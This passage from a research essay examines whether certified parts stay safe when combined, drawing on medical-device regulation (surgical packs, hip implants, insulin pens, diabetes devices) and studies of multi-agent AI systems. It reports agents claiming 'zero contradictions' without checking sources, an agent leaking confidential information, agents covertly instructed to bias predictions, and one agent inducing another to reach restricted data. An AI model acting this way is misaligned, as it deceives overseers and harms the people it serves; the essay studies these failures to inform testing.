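The Act also does little to help hospitals get information from vendors, because Article 25 obliges suppliers to assist providers but not deployers. A hospital that remains a deployer has to rely on the instructions for use and whatever its contracts include. If the law required hospitals to assess their own chains, it would also have to give them a right to that information.

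But the hospital can test the whole chain without anyone looking inside a model, by comparing System A's rating and System C's alarms with what happened to each patient. It already has the outcomes, and no vendor has all three records unless the hospital shares them.

Only the deployer can run some tests. To check whether its shortlists disadvantage an ethnic group, an employer may need to know the applicants' ethnicity. Under a new Article 4a, deployers of high-risk systems may exceptionally process such data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data wouldn't be enough. Other parties must not be given access to the data, so the employer can't send it to the vendor for testing. Article 4a permits the test but doesn't require it.

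The more serious problem is that a hospital sees too few cases. Suppose 150 of its surgical patients deteriorate in a year, and System A wrongly rated 15 of them low-risk. If System C misses 20% of deteriorations among low-rated patients in general, the hospital should expect three misses among these 15. Seven or more would be a strong warning, since chance would produce that many only about 2% of the time. But if the true miss rate for these patients were 30%, the hospital would expect four or five misses, and it couldn't distinguish that from an unlucky year at the 20% rate.

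So a large hospital would probably notice a very bad combination within a year, but could overlook a moderately bad one for much longer. It would have to keep its logs longer than the six-month minimum. Running old patient records through the systems before connecting them would be quicker and safer, but the hospital would probably need the vendors' help. Several hospitals with the same combination could also pool their results.

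Small deployers can't do much of this. A shop that hires three people a year could test its recruiting tool for a decade and learn almost nothing about its accuracy. A reasonable duty for such a shop would be to use only combinations that the makers or a larger customer have already tested, and to follow the instructions.

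## What device regulators found when approved parts were combined

The four views differ in how far they assume the approval of parts carries over to the whole. The assembler has little left to prove if it carries over completely, but somebody has to assess every combination from scratch if it doesn't carry over at all. Medical devices offer evidence on this question, though its quality varies a lot. Studies of mixed hip implants, for instance, cover more than a million operations, while an Australian reform of surgical packs rests mostly on concerns about what might go wrong.

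### Self-declared packs in Australia

Australia's device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), treats a surgical pack or first aid kit as a medical device. The company that assembles it can have the whole pack assessed or, under certain conditions, declare compliance itself. Self-declaration works much like the EU's Article 22 statement and saves paperwork, because the pack needs only one entry in the national register instead of one for each device inside.

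Self-declaration assumes that every item goes into the pack in its market-ready state. TGA's *Proposed clarification of the regulatory requirements for medical device systems* (2019), a consultation paper, describes several ways assemblers might break that assumption. For example, they may take sterile single-use devices out of their original packaging, put them in the pack and sterilise everything together. Opening the packaging could damage or contaminate a device. The second sterilisation could weaken the device's materials, or fail to kill microbes that got in when the assembler opened the packaging.

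Another concern is ethylene oxide, a gas that sterilises devices but leaves residues that can cause cancer. Suppose the limit is 4 milligrams per patient and a device carries 2.5 milligrams when it leaves its maker. If the assembler's treatment adds another 2.5 milligrams before the first residue has dispersed, the device exceeds the limit, although either treatment alone would have been acceptable. The assembler can't learn this from the maker's certificate, because the maker didn't know about the second treatment.

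First aid kits have a simpler problem, which is that the items inside can expire on different dates. The expiry date on the kit should be the earliest of these and easy to see. Otherwise somebody may use an expired product in an emergency.

It is unclear how often any of this happened. The regulator had discussed "known issues" with manufacturers, clinicians, hospital purchasers and consumer groups at a workshop in February 2019. But its paper mostly describes what "may" happen, and its account of the risks doesn't identify any injured patients or say how many packs were faulty. Besides safety, the regulator's motives included better compliance and closer alignment with EU law, according to the consultation's web page (TGA, 2019).

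*Off-label use of a medical device*, guidance from the UK regulator MHRA, lists failures involving incompatible parts. In one, a defibrillator couldn't deliver a shock because another company's electrodes were incompatible with it. In another, a diagnostic test gave wrong or late results because a laboratory ran it with the wrong software. The list has no dates or numbers, so it is evidence that such failures occur but not that they are common.

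Australia's new rules, which apply only to self-declared packs, took effect on 25 November 2021. Packs already on the register had until 25 November 2025 to comply. The TGA's guidance on the rules differs from the 2019 proposals in a few places.

| Subject | Proposal in 2019 | Rule from November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for each part | The assembler holds a certificate for every device above the lowest risk class | As proposed, and the assembler also holds the maker's own declaration for devices in the lowest class |
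| Opening or changing a device's packaging | The assembler needs a written agreement with the original maker | The assembler needs documents showing that the change did no harm and followed the maker's instructions; a written agreement is one example |
| Sterilisation | The assembler follows the instructions of every maker | As proposed |
| Compatibility | The law defines it, in nearly the same words as the EU | The guidance uses that definition and expects documents showing that the items work together without conflict |
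| Systems and packs | Each gets its own definition | One definition still covers both |

An assembler that changes a device against its maker's instructions becomes responsible for that device and must have it properly assessed. It can apparently still self-declare the pack. This is less strict than Article 22(4) of the MDR, under which a single uncertified device makes the entire pack a new product. It also seems more sensible when the altered part has little effect on the others.

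The Australian reform favours the second view, that the assembler vouches only for the combination. The regulator found self-declaration too vague but kept it, and required assemblers to hold the evidence they previously only had to say existed. Because the regulator had so few documented cases, its decision is more a judgement about risk than a finding that packs are safe or unsafe.

### Hip implants from different makers

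An artificial hip has three main parts: a stem that goes into the thigh bone, a ball called the head that fits onto the top of the stem, and a cup fixed to the pelvis, in which the head moves. Most makers tell surgeons not to combine their parts with another company's. Many surgeons do so anyway, perhaps because they prefer one company's stem and another's cup, or because only one part of an old implant has failed and its maker no longer sells a replacement.

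Australian law does not treat a range of hip implant parts as a system, even if a company markets it as one. The Therapeutic Goods Administration explains that a system under the law is a set of items that belong together, whereas a hip range offers the surgeon optional parts to suit the patient. Each part must be approved, but nobody has to declare anything about the particular set the surgeon implants.

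Tucker, Pickford and colleagues (2015), in *Mixing of components from different manufacturers in total hip arthroplasty*, expected mixed hips to fail more often. They counted a hip as failed if it needed a revision, an operation to replace some or all of the implant. They used the joint registry for England and Wales, which recorded more than 90,000 mixed hips between 2003 and 2013.

In the largest comparison, the mixed hips did slightly better. Of the 48,156 hips in which surgeons had cemented a plastic cup from one company and a stem from another, 1.9% needed a revision within eight years, compared with 2.4% of the 158,178 hips whose cup and stem came from the same company.

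Registries elsewhere have mostly found little difference. The table uses figures from *Meta-Analysis of Brand-Mixed Versus Brand-Unmixed Primary Total Hip Arthroplasty* (Elias, van de Wall and colleagues, 2026) and German figures from *The mix and match approach in primary total hip arthroplasty* (Leitner, Postruznik and colleagues, 2025). Follow-up periods differ between rows, so the percentages can be compared only within a row.

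| Place | Mixed hips | Matched hips | Mixed hips revised | Matched hips revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 85,051 | 393,829 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Netherlands | 18,396 | 142,964 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| New Zealand | 24,537 | 75,195 | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| Germany | 9,398 | 246,885 | 3.58% | 3.61% |
| Ontario, Canada | 824 | 8,240 | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| One hospital in Slovenia | 1,067 | 860 | 6.3% | 3.3% |

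*Trends, Prevalence and Outcomes of Mixing Components from Different Manufacturers* (Kirchner, Zaniletti and colleagues, 2025) is an American study nearly as large as the one from England and Wales. It covered 434,985 operations on patients aged 65 or over. The share of mixed hips rose from under 2% in 2012 to nearly 17% in 2021. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no difference in the risk of revision between mixed and matched hips.

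Such adjustments matter because surgeons don't choose at random which patients get mixed hips. In the American data, 27% of mixed hips and 7% of matched hips had a "dual mobility" cup, which surgeons often use when they expect a high risk of dislocation. In Ontario, the bias may have favored mixed hips. *Outcomes of mixing and matching components in total hip arthroplasty* (Schemitsch, Al-Jabri and Nowak, 2026) found that patients with mixed hips were younger and had fewer other illnesses, so it compared each of them with ten similar patients who had matched hips.

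Elias and colleagues identified six studies covering 1,185,948 hips. Three reported results that allowed for how long each hip had been in place, and in these combined, the revision rate was 3% higher for mixed hips than for matched ones. The uncertainty range was from 3% lower to 8% higher, so the true difference could easily be zero. They rate the certainty of this result as low because all the studies were observational, and they warn that it doesn't mean any particular combination is safe.

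#### Where mixing did go wrong

Slovenia is the exception in the table. Most of the mixed hips there joined one company's head to another company's stem, while surgeons elsewhere mostly used a head and stem from the same company with another company's cup. Leitner and colleagues report that the difference was no longer statistically significant among hips whose head and stem came from the same company.

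In data from England and Wales, Tucker and colleagues also found that 527 hips with a cemented stem and a head from another company were revised significantly more often than 180,778 hips whose stem and head matched. In a separate group with metal cups, 439 hips with mixed parts at both joints had 11 revisions, where Tucker and colleagues would have expected 5. These numbers are small, and the same registry showed no clear effect with uncemented stems.

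The difference has a plausible mechanical explanation. The head grips a tapered cone at the top of the stem, and the most common type of cone is called "12/14" after its diameters in millimetres at each end. But that name doesn't specify the cone's length or surface finish, so two 12/14 cones can have different shapes. A head that doesn't quite fit may move slightly with every step and wear away metal.

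The joint between head and cup tolerates mixed parts better. An international standard requires the cup's plastic lining to be slightly larger than the head's stated size, so heads from different companies usually fit. Ceramic heads and linings are also alike across companies because one supplier happens to make almost all of them.

Parts from different makers seem to work together best where a standard or a shared supplier controls the dimensions that matter, and a shared label is not enough. System C in the hospital chain has a similar problem, because it accepts any risk rating in the right format.

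One pair of products caused more alarm. Surgeons combined Finsbury's MITCH metal head and cup with Stryker's Accolade stem. The TGA counted 400 such combinations in Australia, of which 24 had needed a revision, and the cumulative revision rate was 5% at three years. The Accolade stem had a normal record with other cups, and the MITCH parts had a low revision rate in hip resurfacing, which caps the top of the thigh bone instead of replacing it.

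*MHRA issues new metal-on-metal hip replacement advisory* (Helmanis, 2012) reported that the UK regulator had told surgeons to stop using the MITCH TRH hip system with uncemented Accolade stems, a combination with a revision rate of 10.7% at four years. A month later, DePuy gave surgeons the same instruction, according to the German regulator BfArM's *Safety Notice for the MITCH TRH System, DePuy* (2012).

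This is a weaker example of two sound parts failing together than it first appeared. A patient sued over the combination, but by the time the UK Supreme Court dismissed the claim in *Hastie v Finsbury Orthopaedics* (2022), the statistical case for an unusually high revision rate had largely collapsed. The regulators probably still acted reasonably on the figures they had, but the case shows how hard it is to judge one combination from a few hundred patients.

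Using parts from one manufacturer does not guarantee safety either. In one of Tucker and colleagues' comparisons, matched hips with metal heads and metal resurfacing cups had 2.53 revisions per 100 patient-years, against 1.40 for mixed ones. One faulty cup, the ASR, explained the difference, and without it both groups had a rate of 1.40. MHRA's *Cobalt-chrome modular neck hip replacements* (2026) warned about metal wear in hip systems with a separate neck piece, which adds an extra joint to the implant. It recommended a clinical review for patients with these implants.

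#### What regulators and surgeons advised

In older advice quoted by Tucker and colleagues, the UK regulator said that nobody had assessed the safety of mixed combinations and that surgeons used unapproved ones "under their own liability". Under its current guidance on off-label use, a surgeon with no suitable alternative should document a risk assessment, take precautions and tell the patient.

Surgeons are less strict about mixing parts. The British Orthopaedic Association notes that some of the best registry results come from mixed hips, though it too worries about the joint between head and stem. *EFORT recommendations for off-label use, mix & match and mismatch* (Tucker, Gunther and colleagues, 2021) sets out a European consensus that surgeons should normally use one company's parts, but may mix them if evidence suggests better results. They should avoid combinations of head and stem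 that the makers haven't authorised.

The law in this area follows the fourth view, since it holds the surgeon who connects the parts responsible for that choice. Peters, Hiemstra and colleagues (2020) argue in *To mix or not to mix?* that the surgeon could even count as the manufacturer of the finished hip, although they found no such ruling in the UK, Germany or the Netherlands.

But no surgeon could have discovered most of these findings alone. At the English rates, a surgeon who implanted 200 hips would expect about four revisions in eight years if the parts were mixed and about five if they were matched. Detecting that difference requires a registry with tens of thousands of operations. The hip evidence therefore supports the fourth view only if somebody collects results from many users.

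This evidence also poses a problem for a strict version of the first view. In 2013 alone, surgeons in England, Wales and Northern Ireland used 487 different mixed combinations of stem and cup. Fully assessing each one would have been expensive, and most patients with mixed hips did no worse without an assessment. Testing heads on stems from other companies would have been more useful.

### The device inside a prefilled pen

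In the examples so far, somebody had approved the parts but not the whole. Some drug-device products in the EU had the opposite problem, because an authority approved the whole product but no device specialist had to examine the device part.

EU law has long treated certain combinations of drug and device as medicines. A prefilled disposable insulin pen is one, because the pen and the insulin form a single product that patients can't refill or use separately. A reusable pen with replaceable cartridges is a medical device and needs its own CE mark, although the two pens' mechanisms may be nearly identical.

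Under the old device directive, the device part of the disposable pen had to meet the relevant requirements on safety and performance. The drug company described it in the application for the medicine, which the medicines authority reviewed, but the company didn't need a notified body to review the device part. An empty sterile syringe did need a notified body's review, but a drug company could avoid that review by filling the same syringe and selling it as a medicine. Prefilled syringes, autoinjectors and many inhalers reached patients this way.

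Medicines assessors did consider the device, and could ask whether the pen delivered the right dose and whether the drug stayed stable inside it. However, their main expertise is in medicines, and a notified body for injectors knows more about how springs age or why a needle guard jams.

Article 117 of the MDR changed the procedure for new applications from 26 May 2021. It did so by amending the EU's medicines directive, so the product is still legally a medicine. The drug company must now include one of the following in its application:

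- the device maker's declaration of conformity or a notified body's certificate for the device part, if one exists
- otherwise, a notified body's opinion on whether the device part meets the relevant requirements of the MDR, if that part would need a notified body when sold separately

The notified body's opinion covers only the device part and doesn't lead to a CE mark on the pen. The medicines authority still judges the benefits and risks of the whole product, using the opinion as part of its evidence. Products already on the market did not need an opinion straight away, but a company may need one if it replaces the device or substantially changes its design or purpose.

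The reform is weak evidence about harm. The recital explaining it says that authorities should adequately assess the device part when they authorise the medicine, but gives no figures on faulty pens or injured patients. Lawmakers fixed an obvious inconsistency, and it is hard to tell how many bad devices had been approved because of it.

Article 117 still supports the first view, because one company applies for the whole product and is responsible for it. It also adds the condition that a specialist should check an important part that has no certificate, since the authority examining the whole may not understand every part well enough. The language model behind the recruiting tool is in a similar position to the uncertified injector.

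### Sensors, pumps and controllers for diabetes

American regulators have shown that a combination of medical devices can work without being approved as a single system. The devices treat people with diabetes who need insulin. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a controller (usually software) calculates how much insulin the person needs, and a pump delivers it. A mistake can be fatal because too much insulin can lower glucose to a dangerous level.

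At first, the FDA approved such equipment as complete systems. In 2016, for example, it approved a Medtronic system whose sensor, pump and software all came from Medtronic. This is the usual form of the first view, and it slows changes because a company with a better sensor has to find a partner and seek approval for another complete system.

The agency then created a separate category for each part. It authorised the first sensor meant to work with other companies' products in March 2018, the first such pump in February 2019 and the first such controller in December 2019. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) put the sensor's category into the federal regulations. All three are class II devices with special controls, conditions that every device of that type must meet. A later product that meets them can usually take the 510(k) route, as a surgical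 kit can.

#### How accurate a sensor must be

The sensor's maker must compare its readings with laboratory measurements of blood glucose in a clinical study. The FDA requires minimum shares of the readings to be close to the laboratory value. A normal reading before a meal is roughly 70 to 100 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

| Sensor reading | Close agreement | Agreement within wider limits |
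|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | More than 85% within 15 mg/dL | More than 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | More than 70% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | More than 80% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% |

Across the whole range, more than 87% of readings must also be within 20% of the laboratory value. The lower end of a 95% confidence interval has to exceed these thresholds, so narrowly exceeding them in a small study isn't enough. For example, a sensor would fail if 87% of its low readings were close but the study had so few low readings that the true share could well be under 85%.

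Other conditions cover the errors that would be most dangerous for automatic dosing. The sensor may never read below 70 when the true value is above 180, or above 180 when the true value is below 70. It may only very rarely show glucose rising when it is falling fast, because a controller acting on that reading might add insulin when it would do the most harm.

The thresholds depend on the sensor's reading rather than the patient's actual glucose level. This suits a connected device because the controller receives only the reading. A reading of 65 must be reliable to a known degree, whoever made the sensor.

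FDA approval for a sensor to connect to another device depends partly on what that device will do with the data, not only on the sensor's accuracy. The FDA has a separate product code for integrated sensors that may send data to other devices but are not meant for automated insulin dosing. A person must decide how to respond to readings from these sensors.

#### Who answers for the connection

The pump's special controls deal mainly with the connection. Its maker must have a tested interface specification, including secure pairing and reliable transmission, and a process for sharing that specification with other companies and checking that they have implemented it correctly. The pump must send the controller information about its battery, its insulin supply and any alarms. It must stay safe if it receives a command outside the permitted range, and it must switch to safe treatment, such as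 a preset rate of insulin, if the connection fails. It must also keep a record of critical events so the companies can later work out what happened.

The controller's maker has the largest share of the work. It must specify how well a sensor and pump have to perform before they may connect, and have a strategy for ensuring that they meet those specifications. It must also provide clinical data on how well the controller works in its intended users. For the first controller, Tandem's Control-IQ, this included a six-month trial with 168 people who had type 1 diabetes. Those who received the new system used Control-IQ with one model of Tandem pump and one model of Dexcom sensor.

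So someone tested a complete chain at least once. Because the categories are separate, a company need not repeat all the testing each time it adds a suitable part. In early 2024, for instance, Tandem made its pump and controller available with a sensor from Abbott, Dexcom's main rival.

No single company holds an approval that covers every combination. The sensor's maker is responsible for the readings and for sending them reliably, the pump's maker for carrying out valid commands safely, and the controller's maker for the dosing decisions and the choice of eligible partners. The companies must also agree on who investigates complaints and reports injuries, because a patient with dangerously low glucose won't know which of the three devices caused it. These requirements go further than the FDA's five-day reporting rule for the drug and the laser, because the diabetes companies must plan the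 connection before patients use it.

The arrangement favours the third view, that the makers share the duty but the controller's maker bears more of it than the others. It is better evidence that shared responsibility is workable than that it is safer, because the FDA did not compare patients with mixed devices to patients with single-company systems.

It also depends on unusually favourable conditions. The FDA knew what the parts would be used for, and a laboratory can check any glucose reading within minutes. Nobody can check a single surgical risk score that way. If System A gives a patient a 4% risk of death and the patient survives, the score may still have been wrong, so its maker can only test such scores on large groups of patients with known outcomes.

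## Whether AI parts keep their tested properties when connected

The FDA can approve glucose sensors separately from insulin pumps because it limits how often and how badly a sensor may be wrong. AI parts can also come with tested error rates, but an assembler can conclude less from those rates than one might expect.

Suppose a system has three AI parts in a row, each part errs on 5% of cases, and any error spoils the result. The system is right 95% of the time if the parts all err on the same cases, 85.7% (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) if their errors are independent, and 85% if no two parts err on the same case. The parts' certificates would look identical in all three situations. With ten such parts, the system could be right anywhere from 50% to 95% of the time.

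*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a general lower bound on a system's reliability, under which a system of n unchecked parts fails at most n times as often as a single part. A company that needs a three-part system to be right 99% of the time can therefore buy parts that each err on no more than 0.33% of cases, without knowing how the errors overlap. But each part must keep that error rate on the inputs it receives from the other parts, which may differ from the inputs it was tested on.

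*MASIF* (2026), a study of small errors in multi-agent systems (several AI agents working together), points out that runs can succeed despite such errors because later steps can absorb them. Some systems also have their parts vote on an answer. If three parts answer the same question and each independently errs 5% of the time, the majority is wrong in only about 0.7% of cases. Voting doesn't help if the parts err on the same cases, which is a real danger when they run on the same underlying model.

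### An update that improves one system and weakens the chain

In the hospital chain, the ward monitor (System C) uses tighter alarm thresholds for patients whom the surgical risk score (System A) rates high-risk. The following invented figures show what an update to the score could do.

Suppose System C catches 90% of deteriorations in patients labelled high-risk and 70% in the rest. If System A labels 60% of the patients who deteriorate as high-risk, the chain catches 0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 70% = 82% of deteriorations. System A's vendor then releases an update that labels only 45% of these patients as high-risk. The chain now catches 0.45 × 90% + 0.55 × 70% = 79%. Out of 1,000 deteriorating patients, the hospital misses 210 instead of 180, even though System C has not changed.

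The new score may well be more accurate than the old one. Perhaps the old version gave many patients a 6% risk of death when their true risk was 4%. If the cut-off for "high-risk" is 5%, correcting this error moves those patients below it. System A would do better in its own test, and the ward would probably have fewer false alarms. But some of the patients who lost their tight thresholds will still deteriorate.

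A certificate for System C that gave only the overall figure of 82% would be wrong after the update. If the maker reported the 90% and the 70% separately, the hospital could work out the new total from the share of patients with each label.

Even then, the 70% may not hold for the 150 patients in every 1,000 whom the update moved to the loose thresholds, so the hospital would have to test System C on them.

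### Fair parts in an unfair whole

Computer scientists have proved that fairness has a similar problem. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) mostly uses a definition called individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision have similar chances of a good outcome. More exactly, the gap between two people's chances may not exceed a measure of how much they differ for that purpose, such as the difference in their qualifications.

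Algorithms that are fair by this definition can produce unfair results when they compete. Suppose two people equally qualified for a job visit a website with one advertising slot. A job advertiser bids for each of them 80% of the time. A household goods advertiser bids for the first visitor 60% of the time and the second 10% of the time, because their interest in household goods differs. It wins the slot whenever both advertisers bid. Each advertiser is fair for its own purpose, but the first visitor sees the job ad 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.4) and the second sees it 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9).

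Two advertising algorithms that are each fair on their own can produce unfair results when they compete for the same ad slot. Dwork and Ilvento proved that no rule for choosing between the advertisers prevents this for every pair of fair algorithms, but they did not show that most pairs are unfair together.

Unfairness can also arise when people get several chances at the same thing. If two employers independently give one applicant a 10% chance of a job and another a 20% chance, the applicants' chances of at least one offer are 19% and 36%, so the gap grows from 10 to 17 percentage points. If each employer instead gives them chances of 60% and 70%, their chances of at least one offer are 84% and 91%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.

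Adding a fair decision-maker to a fair system keeps the system fair if both the existing system and the new decision-maker give everyone at least an even chance of success.

Averages for whole groups can diverge too. In another example from Dwork and Ilvento, everyone in group B has a 75% chance of success, while half of group A has a 50% chance and the other half is certain to succeed, so both groups average 75%. If everyone gets two independent tries and needs to succeed only once, group B averages 93.75% and group A 87.5%. If applicants instead had to pass the same screening twice, group A would do better, averaging 62.5% to group B's 56.25%. So a screening tool that passes both groups at the same average rate in its own test could favour either of them, depending on how an employer uses it.

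This can sometimes be fixed without changing the parts. The website could pick one of the advertisers at random, without looking at the visitor, and let only that advertiser decide. With a coin toss, each visitor would see the job ad 40% of the time, but the slot would stay empty more often.

Later work found the same problem in other arrangements. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) gives an example in which an AI system decides some cases and passes the rest to a human expert. Each would be fair if it decided every case, but their combined decisions are unfair. A recruiting tool that passes difficult applications to a fair-minded recruiter could have this problem.

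*From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024) studies job recommendations. In these systems, one model retrieves possible vacancies, others predict whether the user will click or apply, and a formula adds up the predictions with fixed weights. If two groups of users value these outcomes differently, the same weights can serve one group better even if each model is fair.

But Hsu and colleagues also proved that the system recommends the best vacancy if every model is calibrated, the weights match the user's preferences and the retrieval step hasn't removed that vacancy. A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. A maker could test and certify a single part for calibration, but the other conditions depend on the assembler.

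*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a comparable proof for safety. It calls a system unsafe if any agent in it ever requests a program from a dangerous set. The paper constructs pairs of agents that never make such a request alone, whatever their input, but do so together. Each of these agents has a number, and a pair is unsafe only if the numbers match. An agent could therefore pass a test with 99 partners and fail with the hundredth.

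### Why agent systems fail

These proofs show what can go wrong, but not how often. Several groups have therefore collected failures of real agent systems and sorted them by cause.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined 1,642 recorded runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. They attributed 44.2% of failures to system design, 32.3% to misalignment between agents (one agent ignoring another's input, for example) and 23.5% to poor verification. Redesigning a system around the same model raised its success by up to 15.6%, so a model's reliability depends partly on the system around it. The 44.2% shouldn't all count as evidence against testing parts, because it includes agents that disobeyed their task description, which an agent can also do alone.

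*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) analysed 1,196 failures from GitHub, where developers share code and report faults. It attributed 51.7% to the agent's own behaviour, 47.5% to outside conditions and 0.8% to a mixture. The most common type, at 26.3%, was the failure of an external tool or programming interface. A certificate for the agent wouldn't prevent these tool and interface failures.

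The tiny mixed share may understate how much interactions matter, because the researchers chose a main cause wherever the evidence allowed. They used the mixed label only when both sides contributed materially or the evidence didn't settle the question. Developers are also probably quicker to report a crash than a plausible but wrong answer.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 recorded runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller. It reports no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One lead agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the four. Checks happened only where the protocol required them, such as when software automatically compared two results.

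Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that a system of connected AI parts is only as reliable as its least reliable part unless the protocol does the checking. Their study identifies kinds of failure but doesn't estimate how common each is.

The study also shows that a test of the whole system can miss problems if it looks only at the result. In one scenario, two agents settled a dispute over a service failure for $24,000. The settlement passed all ten checks on the outcome, but the vendor's agent scored only 4 out of 10 for conduct because it had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the failure.

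### Testing the same models alone and together

The most useful experiments for certification measure a property in each part and then again in the whole. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues did this in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025) for 20 systems, each made of three different language models. The models predicted people's income or credit risk, discussing each case until they agreed or reached five rounds. One measure of bias was the gap in accuracy between men and women.

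In one system, the models had gaps of 10.8 to 11.5 percentage points alone and 13.3 or 13.6 together, depending on the discussion format. Another system had a smaller gap than its models, at 9.2 or 7.7 points compared with 9.5 to 10.9. Across all systems, the median change was a reduction on most measures, but in extreme cases bias rose up to tenfold.

Some of these changes may be noise. The income test used 488 people, so a change of two percentage points can result from a handful of predictions. A tiny bias may also still be small after a tenfold increase. Even so, a regulator who saw only the single models' results would have had no good way to tell which systems would get worse.

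In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents predict whether students would pass a course, and covertly instructed some of them to favour one sex in borderline cases. In the most elaborate version, an explanation agent described patterns in the data and a prediction agent made a forecast. If the forecast disagreed with a conventional statistical model, a judge agent decided.

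The table shows how far instructions to favour female students shifted predictions for one set of maths students. Zero means no shift. The middle column is the sum of the effects of biasing each agent alone.

| Language model | Sum of the three separate effects | All three agents biased together |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
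| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise Gemini, whose combined effect was nearly twice the sum of the parts' separate effects, and write that the other models show similar patterns. Their figures don't really support that, since the combined effect was smaller than the sum for three of the five models. Adding up the parts' results therefore underestimated the combined effect for Gemini and overestimated it for those three.

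For example, biasing only Gemini's judge produced an effect of 0.008, which an examiner could reasonably have ignored. When the other agents were biased too, more of their forecasts disagreed with the statistical model, so more cases went to the biased judge. But the statistical model was a good safeguard against a single biased agent. The effect of a biased prediction agent was on average 74% smaller than in a simpler version without the model or the judge.

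The best design for a system can be easier to predict than how well it will perform. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 configurations on six benchmarks, with the same tools, prompts and computing budget. Teams of agents did anywhere from 80.8% better to 70% worse than a single agent. A statistical model built from measurements of the task, the agents and their coordination explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, but picked the best arrangement for 87% of configurations it hadn't seen. A developer could use such a model to choose a design, but not to certify how well it will work.

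Central checking also limited the growth of errors in the agents' working records. Errors multiplied 4.4 times when a coordinating agent checked the agents' output, and 17.2 times when the agents worked separately and nobody checked it. These factors don't measure how often the final result was wrong, so they can't be used directly in the calculation for three parts in a row.

### Contracts between parts

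Software engineers often extend an interface specification into a contract, which also guarantees certain properties of a part's outputs if its inputs are as specified. The FDA's conditions for diabetes devices work much the same way.

*Maat* (2026) applies this idea to language model agents. Fixed rules, instead of another language model, check the work whenever one agent hands it to the next. For example, the rules can check that required fields are present and that names stay consistent between steps. The paper matches its rules to several failure types that Cemri and colleagues identified, but describes this as conceptual coverage, not proof that the rules prevent those failures. A rule that checks for required fields would catch a missing risk score but not an incorrect one.

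A contract for the hospital chain would also need numbers. Suppose the hospital requires the chain to catch at least 80% of deteriorations. With catch rates of 90% and 70%, System A must label at least half of the deteriorating patients as high-risk. The updated version labels only 45% of them as high-risk, so it would break the contract, and a test on old patient records would show this.

The hospital could set this out in an assurance case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The main claim would be the 80% figure. Supporting claims would cover System C's two catch rates, the share of patients whom System A labels correctly, and whether the catch rates hold for patients given each of System A's labels. System C's maker can supply evidence for the catch rates in its own test population. Evidence for the last claim must come from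 patients whom both systems have assessed.

### What a part's certificate could support

A certificate is most useful for properties that don't depend on what the other parts do, such as access rights. If no agent in a system has credentials for the payroll database, and software outside the agents enforces this, the system can't open the database. But if one agent has the credentials, another may be able to get it to fetch the data, so restricting a single agent isn't enough.

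| Property | What a part's certificate could support | What needs a test of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Output format, units and range | That the part produces what its specification describes | Whether the receiving part interprets the output correctly |
| Error rate | The rate for each stated type of input, and so a worst case for the system | How the parts' errors overlap |
| Calibration | That predicted probabilities are right for a stated population | Whether they remain right for the people and cut-offs in actual use |
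| Access to tools and data | What the part itself can reach | What it can obtain through other parts |
| Fairness | Equal treatment in the part's own decisions | Fairness of the final outcomes, including for smaller groups |
| Safe behaviour of agents | Behaviour when working alone | Behaviour with the actual partners |

Smaller groups need particular attention. Dwork and Ilvento describe a job advertiser that notices it is reaching too few women and raises its bids for them. The numbers for men and women then match, but a household goods advertiser outbids it for new mothers, so they continue to miss the job ads. The job advertiser may not have the right to collect data on who is a parent, so its own tests wouldn't show the gap.

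Recent guidance favours testing the assembled system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents in a controlled environment, in the configuration planned for use, and letting them interact over many rounds, because some failures build up slowly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks deployers to test how agents interact even if each one has passed its own evaluation, and asks developers to consider how errors might spread, including through shared components.

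## Who must act when a part changes or fails

A test of an assembled system covers only the versions of the parts it contained at the time. AI suppliers often release several new versions a year, so someone has to decide when the old results no longer apply. Someone also has to warn the other companies when a part turns out to be faulty.

### When a change requires a new assessment

Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system, even if its current user keeps using it. Under Article 3(23), a later change is substantial only if the provider left it out of the initial assessment and the change affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

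The definition draws on the Commission's *Blue Guide*. According to Schnurr, the guide treats a modified product as a new one if it meets all of these criteria:

- Its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not cover.
- The type of hazard has changed, or the level of risk has risen.
- Someone supplies the modified product or puts it into service.

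A factory that replaces a saw's worn motor with an identical one has only repaired the saw. If it installs a much faster motor, the blade may throw wood too hard for the guard to stop, and the factory has in effect made a new product.

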